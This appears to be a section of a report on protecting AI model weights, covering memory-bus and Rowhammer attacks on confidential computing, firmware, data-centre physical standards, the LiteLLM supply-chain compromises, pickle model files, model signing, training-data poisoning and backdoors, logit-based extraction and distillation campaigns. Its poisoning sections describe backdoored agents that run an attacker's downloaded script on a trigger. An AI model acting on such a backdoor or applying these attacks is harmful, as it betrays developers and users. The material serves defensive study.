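Recording is useful because current server processors use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) compares this to a codebook. The attacker makes the processor write known values, notes how each one looks on the bus, and recognises them when they reappear. This works only for data with few possible values. Each 16-byte block of encrypted data can hold eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list.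 Cryptographic keys are a better target because the processor handles them in small pieces.

To sign an attestation, the processor picks a secret random number and works through it a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it reads one entry from a small table in memory. An attacker who recorded the encrypted entries as the processor filled the table can tell which one it reads. If the table has 16 entries, each reading reveals four bits, so 64 readings reveal a 256-bit number. The signature itself consists of two public numbers, r and s, which satisfy

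s × k = h + r × d (modulo n)

Here k is the secret random number, h is derived from the hash of the signed message, d is the private key and n is a publicly known constant. Once the attacker knows k, only d is unknown. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recovered an Intel attestation key this way from a single signing operation.

Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with the bus instead. Its interposer grounds two of the address wires while the server is running, so that two addresses lead to the same memory cell. The attacker can then move encrypted data from a victim's TEE into a TEE they control, and the processor decrypts it for them. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) describes an earlier attack that created duplicate addresses by tampering with a memory module. Intel and AMD responded by adding a check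 for duplicates when the server starts. Battering RAM evades this check because it creates the duplicates only afterwards.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | About $10 | Creates duplicate addresses at start-up | False AMD attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | Creates duplicate addresses later | Readable data from an Intel TEE; false AMD attestation |
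| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | Records traffic on DDR4 memory | Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Records traffic on DDR5, the newer type | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD TEE |
| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | Discards writes to memory | Processor accepts old data as current |

The attacks also need control of the server's software. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail takes about three minutes but requires a compromised operating system kernel. The Hacker News (2026) reports a similar requirement for DDRop, which researchers disclosed in September 2026.

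### Why the makers accepted this weakness

Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers had stronger memory encryption that also protected against replayed data. To detect old data, a processor needs a freshness check, such as a version number for each block of memory, updated at every write. It must also protect the version numbers, or an attacker could replay those too. The extra reading and checking were tolerable when the protected memory was at most 512 megabytes. Server TEEs had to cover a terabyte, with hundreds of gigabytes crossing the bus every second, so the makers dropped the check and chose deterministic encryption.

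They also left data centre operators to deal with physical access. That choice was easier to justify when tapping a memory bus seemed to require a specialist laboratory. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier estimates of about $170,000 for the equipment, but built their own from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

Intel and AMD have kept to this position. Intel (2025) said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection it had offered since 2021, and that it would not list them in the public register of vulnerabilities. It gave the same answer for DDR5 machines in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no mitigations either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

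Intel recommends an optional integrity mode on its newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode stores a tag with each block of memory so that the processor can detect changes to the block. It doesn't prevent an attacker from recording data, and a tag alone can't identify old data, because that data had a valid tag when the processor wrote it. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could replace the encryption engine in existing processors, so a full repair has to wait for new chips.

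### What this means for a rented data centre

TEE.fail requires control of the server's software and the ability to open the machine, and a cloud company has both. Confidential computing can still keep out a remote administrator, or a technician who doesn't control the software. It offers much less protection if the company wants the weights, or if a government can compel the company to help. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes for Battering RAM, and notes that the attack leaves no trace.

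A thief may not need to enter the data centre. Each Intel processor has its own attestation key, and a thief can buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to forge attestations. A key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor can't detect that the key has leaked, so a thief who also has the encrypted weights and can reach the service can decrypt them.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of this chain. They ran programs outside any TEE and still passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing checks by presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer. They targeted blockchain services and applications built with a public toolkit, and did not try to steal a leading developer's weights. But this method would work on any key service that relies on the same attestations without checking which machine sent them.

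The key service can stop this thief by accepting only processors known to be in a secure building. Intel also advises customers to consider who physically controls a machine, and says owners can identify their own platforms during attestation. A list of approved processors doesn't stop someone from attacking one of them, so the building still needs guards and locks.

The weights are harder to tap once they reach a data-centre GPU, because its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer. But *CloakLM* (2026) points out that software usually stores weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, which makes them an unusually stable target.

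### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

A memory cell stores a bit as an electric charge, which leaks away unless the memory regularly refreshes it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of cells many times in quick succession. This makes neighbouring rows leak faster, and some of their bits may flip before the next refresh. The attacker needs no extra equipment, only the ability to run a program on the machine.

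*GPUHammer* (2025) extended the Rowhammer attack to NVIDIA GPUs. The researchers found eight bit flips on an A6000 workstation card and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. A few flips in the right places were enough to damage a model's accuracy. According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). ECC stores extra bits alongside the data so that the GPU can correct one wrong bit in a small block and detect two.

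Later attacks could help steal a model, not just damage it, because they flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's memory is. A flipped bit there can give the attacker's program access to memory that belongs to someone else, including the host computer's. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes the GeForge attack, which gave the attacker full control of the host. On a server without confidential computing, that control is enough to read the weights.

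These attacks still produced too few flips to defeat ECC. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) produced far more. Memory chips have a built-in defence that detects heavily used rows, so earlier attackers spent much of their time reading decoy rows to divert it. Lin and colleagues worked out when the defence acts, and read the important rows up to 6.6 times as often as *GPUHammer* had.

| Attack | GPU | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off |
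|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

With ECC on, the A6000 suffered about one double flip an hour. The GPU detects a double flip and shuts down, but only after about 10 milliseconds, which is long enough for an attacker to use the corrupted entry. A triple flip can escape detection. Lin and colleagues found 26 usable double flips and one usable triple flip. They spent four days searching for suitable flips without triggering the shutdown, then gained access to the memory they wanted in under two minutes.

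NVIDIA's August 2026 advice, which OSG (2026) summarises for operators of shared research computers, is to combine ECC with an IOMMU, a component that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. This should block or greatly limit the route to the host. The researchers report that it stopped the double-flip attack, but that the rarer triple flip still gave them control of the host. NVIDIA also recommends monitoring for memory errors. A driver update alone can't fix the flaw. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November as the attack code's publication date.

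All four GPUs that Lin and colleagues successfully attacked are workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. The same attack produced no bit flips on seven other types of card, including newer ones and an A30 with HBM. Neither their paper nor *GPUHammer* tested the H100 or the Blackwell accelerators that run leading models. The negative results are mildly reassuring, but Lin and colleagues tuned their attack to one kind of built-in defence, and a different chip may need a different attack pattern.

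The attacker also has to run their own GPU code near the weights. A server that only answers customers' requests prevents this if it accepts only approved programs. A research cluster is more exposed, because employees and their AI agents constantly run new code on it.

### Power, timing and radio signals

Memory addresses can act as a side channel. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), the paper behind the $170,000 estimate, describes an attack that also tapped the bus but recorded only the addresses, which TEEs leave unencrypted. This revealed a protected program's pattern of memory use, and Intel acknowledged that the attack was valid. Hiding the pattern completely would require constant traffic on the bus, even when the processor had nothing to fetch.

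For a language model, the pattern of memory addresses would reveal more about the model's structure than about its weights. A dense model reads all its weights for every token, whatever their values. In a mixture-of-experts model, the addresses also show which experts handled a token, which may reveal something about the customer's text.

Timing attacks don't need an interposer if the attacker's program shares hardware with the target. In their study of Intel's TDX, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out that the host still shares physical hardware with the virtual machine it cannot read. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) concerns a similar problem between GPUs, so giving each customer a separate GPU may not completely isolate customers from each other.

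Most side channels can leak a key but are too slow to leak a whole model. One exception is HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from changes in encrypted memory, according to a history of confidential computing by Unmitigated Risk. AMD's newest processors can hide the encrypted memory from the host's software to prevent such attacks, but Chuang and colleagues got around this by reading it from the memory bus.

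Chips and cables also give off radio waves, and the power a chip draws varies with the work it does. An attacker with suitable equipment may be able to pick up these signals from outside the room. Governments have long shielded rooms that hold classified computers for this reason, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that ordinary data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions.

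### Firmware and management controllers

Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine every program that runs later. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking the signature on microcode, the lowest layer of a processor's instructions. An attacker with administrator access but no special equipment could make malicious microcode that passed the check and use it to break into a TEE. AMD could fix this flaw with an update, unlike the weakness in its memory encryption.

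Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets staff restart the server, monitor its temperature or replace its firmware remotely. It works even when the main operating system is off. An intruder who takes over the management network connecting these controllers can reach many servers at once, undetected by the security software running on them. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends protecting this network as strongly as a company's most privileged systems, isolating it from other networks and vetting firmware suppliers.

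Flaws in management software are a current problem. In August 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in its *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), told customers to update several NVIDIA products, including Unified Fabric Manager, which manages the networks that connect servers in a cluster. An operator has to install such updates promptly, but each one changes code that the weights depend on, so a developer needs to test and approve it without leaving the flaw unpatched for months.

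### What the building has to do

Since chipmakers won't fix existing chips to resist physical attacks, the developer has to keep attackers away from the chips. Thiergart and colleagues base their draft SL5 standard on the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence.

| Area | Draft SL5 requirement |
|---|---|
| Entrances | Two interlocking doors, with sensors to stop anyone following an authorised person through |
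| People inside | At least two authorised people at all times; a continuous escort for everyone else |
| Walls | An unbroken enclosure including floor and ceiling, with no windows unless safety codes require them |
| Emissions | Radio shielding, filtered power and no wireless devices; shielded racks for machines that process the weights |
| Cables leaving the area | Encryption, plus hardened conduits and alarms |
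| AI chips | Protection against tampering with the cores and memory that hold unencrypted data |

The draft also requires motion detectors and alarms. Guards must respond within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or fifteen if it is locked away. The TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes, so an alarm on the server itself would come too late. The outer fences and doors have to detect the intruder earlier and slow them down.

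A tamper-evident seal on a server can show that somebody opened the case, though it doesn't keep anyone out. This matters for an attack like Battering RAM, which leaves no other trace. Staff have to inspect the seals and take a machine out of service if one is broken. A tamper-responding device automatically erases its keys when its sensors detect an intrusion. The draft requires this class of protection for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, but AI accelerators have no equivalent yet.

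Broken hardware also needs protection, because a failed drive may still hold readable weights, and returning it to the manufacturer takes them out of the building. Encrypting the drive and destroying its key removes most of the risk, and shredding the drive protects the weights if a copy of the key survives. Destroying storage media doesn't require a special building, and the government security rules that SL5 builds on already cover it.

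Shielding works only if the enclosure has no gaps, but every pipe, air duct and power cable has to pass through it. Adding shielding to a working data centre could mean moving the servers out and rebuilding the rooms. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want it designed in from the start. Their task force aims to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch to it within six months of deciding to. A developer that rents space has to agree on the shielding with the landlord before construction.

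One notable weakness of the draft, compared with the government's system, is that it lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager certify that a building meets the rules. That person may be under pressure to open an expensive data centre on time.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) proposes starting with a much simpler facility instead of adding controls to an ordinary one. The facility would have fixed software, no network connection, few people on site and tight limits on what anyone can bring in. It would also tolerate delays and interruptions, so technicians wouldn't have to go to a machine as soon as it develops a fault. Such a facility might suit a long training run that can pause and resume, but it would be a poor fit for a chatbot that has to answer customers at any hour.

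### Checking where a chip is

Governments that restrict chip exports have a related interest in tamper-resistant hardware. Under one proposal, a chip would prove its location by signing a reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds shows the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Other proposals for hardware-enabled governance would have chips report or limit how their owners use them.

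Location checks are meant to catch chips smuggled to another country. They don't stop anyone from copying weights off a chip at its approved location. They can help indirectly if a key service sends keys only to machines at approved sites, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects adopted location checks after TEE.fail. But a thief who extracts a chip's signing key can put it in another device near the trusted server and have that device reply instead. Location checks therefore depend on the same protected keys as attestation.

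## Supply-chain integrity: software, model files and chips

AI developers make only part of what they run. The rest comes from a supply chain that includes training data from the web, open-source packages (free software components that anyone can reuse), the build systems that turn source code into finished programs, model files from other organisations, firmware, chips and contractors. Someone who tampers with one of these can get into a developer's network without breaking in, because the developer installs the tampered part.

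A supply-chain compromise can let an attacker steal the weights, for example through a malicious package that copies the credentials of an engineer who has access to them. It can also let an attacker alter the weights so that the model misbehaves when the attacker wants it to. Alteration may go unnoticed for longer than theft. It doesn't require moving terabytes out of the network, so egress limits can't stop it, and the altered model may pass every ordinary test.

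### Two malicious releases of one package

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets software use models from many companies through one interface. It often holds its users' access keys for those models, which makes it attractive to thieves. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026.

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the March attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. The Trivy compromise exposed a token that let the attackers publish LiteLLM releases on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious versions were available for 2 hours 32 minutes and users downloaded them over 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the newest version.

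In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Wang (2026) traces the October attack to May, when LiteLLM's staff accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. They removed the file containing the key but never cancelled the key itself. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the system and found a token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account, where it keeps its source code. This token gave control over all the code, although the agents only needed to propose changes. The attacker also used the token to steal two engineers' tokens.

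A release normally needed approval from a special account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM's official pipeline then built and signed the malicious version. Two-party authorisation does not stop an attacker who holds two people's tokens, and Wang adds that the owner's token could have switched off the stricter rule anyway.

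PyPI offered the compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 for about 1 hour 45 minutes. Martin (2026) reports about 49,000 downloads in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the malware ran every time Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. According to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), it collected cloud credentials, saved browser passwords and the model keys in LiteLLM's database. On cloud servers, it also requested the server's own credentials, which matter most for weight security because an inference server needs permission to read the weights.

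The attacker seems to have wanted free use of models more than copies of them. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could access. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Users wait three days before installing a new version | Would have protected them | Would have protected them |
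| Users fix the exact version and its hash in a lock file | Would have protected them | Would have protected them |
| The publisher uses short-lived publishing tokens | Would probably have stopped it | Did not stop it |
| The publisher cancels exposed keys | Would have helped only if done before the upload | Would have stopped it |

The three-day wait that PyPI recommends relies on somebody else discovering the malware in the meantime, which happened within hours in both cases. The wait also delays urgent security fixes unless users make exceptions for them. After March, LiteLLM adopted short-lived publishing tokens, which become useless almost at once if stolen, but the October attacker controlled the pipeline that requests them.

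### Build records and component lists

Build provenance is a record of how a program was built, including which source code and build system were used. The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades these records. At level 1 a record exists, but it may be easy to forge. At level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps, so malicious code in a build can't forge the record.

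PyPI (2025) reported that only 17 per cent of uploads that year included a signed attestation about the package, so a developer that insisted on attestations would have to reject most new Python releases. It also reported that more than 50,000 projects used its short-lived publishing tokens.

The October version of LiteLLM would have passed a check limited to whether the official pipeline had built the package. The attacker had pointed the pipeline at a different code repository, so a record of the repository used could have revealed the switch if somebody had compared it with the usual one. None of the three levels certifies that the source code is harmless.

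A software bill of materials lists the components of a finished system. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for models and datasets as well as packages. After the October attack, a company with an accurate list could look up which of its servers had version 1.107.0 without searching them all. A company can't tell from the list that a component is malicious until someone discovers the problem. Companies often keep these lists private, so their adoption is harder to measure than adoption of PyPI's attestations.

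### Model files that run code

Some model files can run programs as soon as someone opens them. Python's pickle format stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. One instruction fetches a function from Python's libraries, and another calls that function with values from the file. These instructions normally rebuild tables of weights, but a malicious file can use them to run operating-system commands with the permissions of whoever opened the file.

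Safer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store only data, including the model's numbers and the shapes of the tables that hold them. They have no instruction for calling a function, so the loading program only has to read the data.

Pickle remains common on Hugging Face. *PickleBall* (2025) found it in about 45 per cent of popular repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3 per cent of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier study also counted older repositories, so pickle's share may not have fallen that far, but the figures suggest that most new models use safer formats. The pickle files in *DITTO*'s sample include one from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

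Hugging Face scans pickle files with a tool that mainly checks which functions a file names. The same function can serve a legitimate or a malicious purpose, so the tool wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Qin and colleagues count as harmless all 21 models in the survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". Scanners can also miss attacks. A file can alter the table that Python uses to translate code numbers into functions, then call a dangerous function by its number without naming it. One widely used scanner missed every file that did this.

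Qin and colleagues' scanner simulates loading a model file without carrying out the risky steps. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the 959 harmless ones. The researchers assembled the set from attacks they knew about, so the scanner might miss new kinds of attack.

A developer can avoid most of this by banning pickle for its own weights. But its researchers also download small models, perhaps to filter training data. Opening one on a research cluster could run an attacker's code near the weights, so it is safer to convert the file on a separate machine first.

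### Signing a model, step by step

Model signing shows whether anyone has changed the numbers in a file, which a safe format does not. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a standard method in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.

1. The signer's program hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
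2. It writes the hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result as a separate file, so the model files stay unchanged.
4. If the signer uses the public Sigstore service, Sigstore confirms the signer's identity through an existing online account, issues a certificate that soon expires, and records the signature in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the recipient's program hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer.

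The last step fails if anyone has changed even a single weight. The recipient has to specify whose signature to expect, because an attacker can validly sign a malicious model under their own name. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require this. A company can search the public log for signatures that someone else has made in its name. A developer that wants to keep a model's existence secret can use its own keys or a private Sigstore service instead.

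A program has to check a model file's signature before loading it, because loading a pickle file can run malicious code hidden inside. If the program checks a file on shared storage and loads it an hour later, an attacker may have replaced the file in between, so the developer has to prevent changes to the checked copy until the model has loaded.

A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key, or control of the signing account, approved exactly the files it covers. It doesn't prove that the signer was honest, that nobody had stolen the key or that the training data was clean. A developer that unknowingly trains a model on malicious data will sign the result in good faith. The signature also doesn't show which model a server is running, which requires attestation.

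### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change its behaviour. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Researchers used to assume an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input.

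The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training tokens. The attack didn't work with 100 documents. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data, both for a backdoor that switched the model from English to German and for one that made it obey harmful requests. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language backdoor.

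Making a model produce gibberish doesn't help anyone steal its weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to send out data. Two later studies help show how far the finding extends.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* whether an outsider could get poisoned documents into training data. They simulated posting comments on web pages and followed them through a typical data-cleaning process. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comment sections, 71.9 per cent of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13 per cent per page tried. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the data would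 therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages and comment on the 6,300 or so that allow it, which automated software could do.

The two results are harder to combine than this suggests, because the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain far less poisoned text. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of false claims written in natural language.

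Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that came closer to one that could lead to theft. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they made 0.1 per cent of the training data malicious, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could change the script without touching the model again.

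One trigger was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The table shows how often the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Weights in the model | File path as trigger | Unusual characters as trigger |
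|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7 per cent figure implies an average success rate of at least 8 per cent per attempt, which is more than enough for an attack on an agent that engineers use all day. The poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger, and they scored as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests. The most effective poison was plain text, such as software documentation, that stated the rule as a fact.

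A poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent came to about 100 million tokens, over 200 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked at 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough for an occasional success, at least in a small model.

The two studies had different results for larger models. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor was stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues, who taught models to prefer one company over another, found that larger models lost more of the preference during later clean training. One possible reason is that ordinary training data often includes opinions about companies but rarely contradicts a rule about an obscure trigger. Neither study tested a model close to the size of the leading ones.

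Developers also face this risk after the main training run. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and saved models can make coding agents run malicious code. Such an agent might have access to the weights if it runs inside a developer's network.

The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for a backdoor by finding prompts that resemble its trigger. On a public test model with the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT", it ranked prompts about deployment first, though none of them set off the backdoor. Someone would still have to interpret the prompts.

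### Looking for altered firmware and chips

A chip passes through designers, factories, assemblers and shippers before it reaches a data centre, and any of them could alter it. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary of draft guidance from NIST, lists tampering with hardware and firmware among the threats to AI data centres, but the draft leaves supply-chain security to a related project.

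| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the firmware's hash with the maker's | Firmware that someone replaced | Malicious firmware that the maker signed; hardware that reports a false hash |
| Checking the chip's certificate | Counterfeit chips | Changes made before the maker certified the chip |
| Photographing or X-raying the circuit board | Added or swapped parts | Changes inside a chip |
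| Measuring power use and timing | Extra circuits that are active | Circuits that stay off until a trigger arrives |
| Grinding down a chip and imaging its layers | Changed circuits | Changes in every chip left intact |

Firmware is the easier of the two to check. Staff can use separate equipment to read it directly from its memory chip instead of relying on the server's own report, but they still need a trustworthy copy to compare it with. An attacker who takes over the maker's build system, as happened at LiteLLM, can get malicious firmware properly signed. Most firmware source code is also secret, so outsiders can't easily inspect it.

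A malicious change to a chip may involve very few of its transistors, and a Blackwell GPU has 208 billion. Power measurements vary slightly even between unaltered chips, which can hide a small extra circuit. Imaging the layers gives the strongest evidence, but it destroys the chip and requires the original design for comparison, which chip makers don't normally give to customers. If an attacker had altered 10 of the 10,000 GPUs in a delivery, a developer that imaged 100 at random would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding an altered one (1 − 0.99¹⁰), even if the inspection never missed a change.

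Buying chips through unpredictable routes makes it harder for an attacker to target one customer, but it doesn't help if the chips were altered at the factory. Egress limits and isolated networks hinder theft even if a chip has been altered, but they don't prevent sabotage, because the chip can corrupt a calculation without sending anything. Repeating a sample of the calculations on another maker's chips may reveal the corruption, unless it occurs only in response to a trigger that the sample doesn't contain.

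## Copying a model through its public interface

Access controls, egress limits and protected chips keep outsiders away from the weights file. Customers still receive the model's answers, and a rival can use these to work out some of the weights (extraction) or to train another model (distillation). The best-known extraction attack recovered one layer of some older models, whereas distillation now happens on a very large scale.

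### Working out the last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered weights from commercial models using ordinary paid access. They took advantage of the last step in a language model's calculation. For each token, the earlier layers produce a list of numbers called the hidden state, and the length of this list is the model's width. The last layer turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

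scores = W × hidden state

W is a table of weights with a row for each token and a column for each number in the hidden state. Meta's early Llama models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but their hidden states had only 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, so the 32,000 token scores can't vary independently.

Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. If the hidden state is (a, b), the scores for the four tokens might be a, b, a + b and 2a − b. One prompt gives the scores 3, 1, 4, 5 and another gives 2, 5, 7, −1. Any other set of scores from this model is a weighted sum of those two. For example, adding them gives 5, 6, 11, 4. An outsider who sees that two sets of scores are enough to produce all the others has learned that the width is 2.

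For a real model, the attacker collects more answers than the largest plausible width and uses singular value decomposition to count how many are linearly independent. On Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion weights, the count stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width.

The same calculation recovers the last layer, W, but only multiplied by an unknown square matrix G. A developer could multiply the last layer by G and undo the change in the earlier layers, and the model would give exactly the same scores. An attacker therefore can't tell from the scores alone which version the developer has.

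No commercial service showed customers all the scores. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but also let customers add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. A large enough bonus pushed four chosen tokens into the top five, next to one that was already there. The attacker could then subtract the bonus, compare the four with the fifth, and repeat this for the rest of the vocabulary.

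| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the attack and confirmed that the widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models, and they did not extract those models' weights.

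OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested forbidding customers from using the bonus and the probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. If the probabilities are hidden, an attacker can still work out the scores by adjusting the bonuses and watching which token the model outputs. This took about 3.7 requests per score, compared with a quarter of a request when the probabilities were visible. Removing the bonus would stop all of these attacks, but some customers use it to control a model's output.

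The attack recovered only the last layer, which in the largest Llama model tested has about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for this layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those are not simple multiplications. The attacks that worried developers in 2026 recovered text from the models rather than their weights.

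### Training a student on the answers

To distill a model, the copier sends a large set of prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. The copier then trains a weaker model, the student, to predict those answers token by token, as it would with any other text. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, says the copier can target particular skills through the choice and number of prompts. The result also depends partly on how much computing power the copier has, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

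Copying a model this way doesn't require a break-in, because the interface is meant to send answers to users. Ten thousand transcripts of 12,000 tokens each take up about half a gigabyte, roughly 1/2,000 the size of a terabyte of weights, so an egress limit won't catch them. Inference verification won't catch them either, because the answers come from the approved weights and contain no hidden data.

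The most valuable material for copying a model is its reasoning trace, the working it writes before its final answer. A student model trained on traces can learn the teacher's method for solving a maths problem, including how to recognise a wrong step, instead of having to infer the method from the answer alone. Developers therefore hide the full trace and usually show a summary.

### The campaigns of 2026

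US agencies warned about six China-based firms in early September. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agencies describe attacks aimed at AI models' reasoning as well as their outputs. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported later that month that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

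The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, one of the targets. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese developers and gives figures for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
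| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

In February, Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges from some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*. Alibaba's campaign alone was more than nine times as large.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the developers mostly used proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards or keys. Some proxies also save their users' conversations and sell them. SenseTime, the sixth developer, bought such transcripts. MiniMax, the seventh, set up its own proxy through a shell company. Anthropic can ban accounts that send suspicious prompts, but it can't stop buyers of old transcripts this way because they never contact Anthropic.

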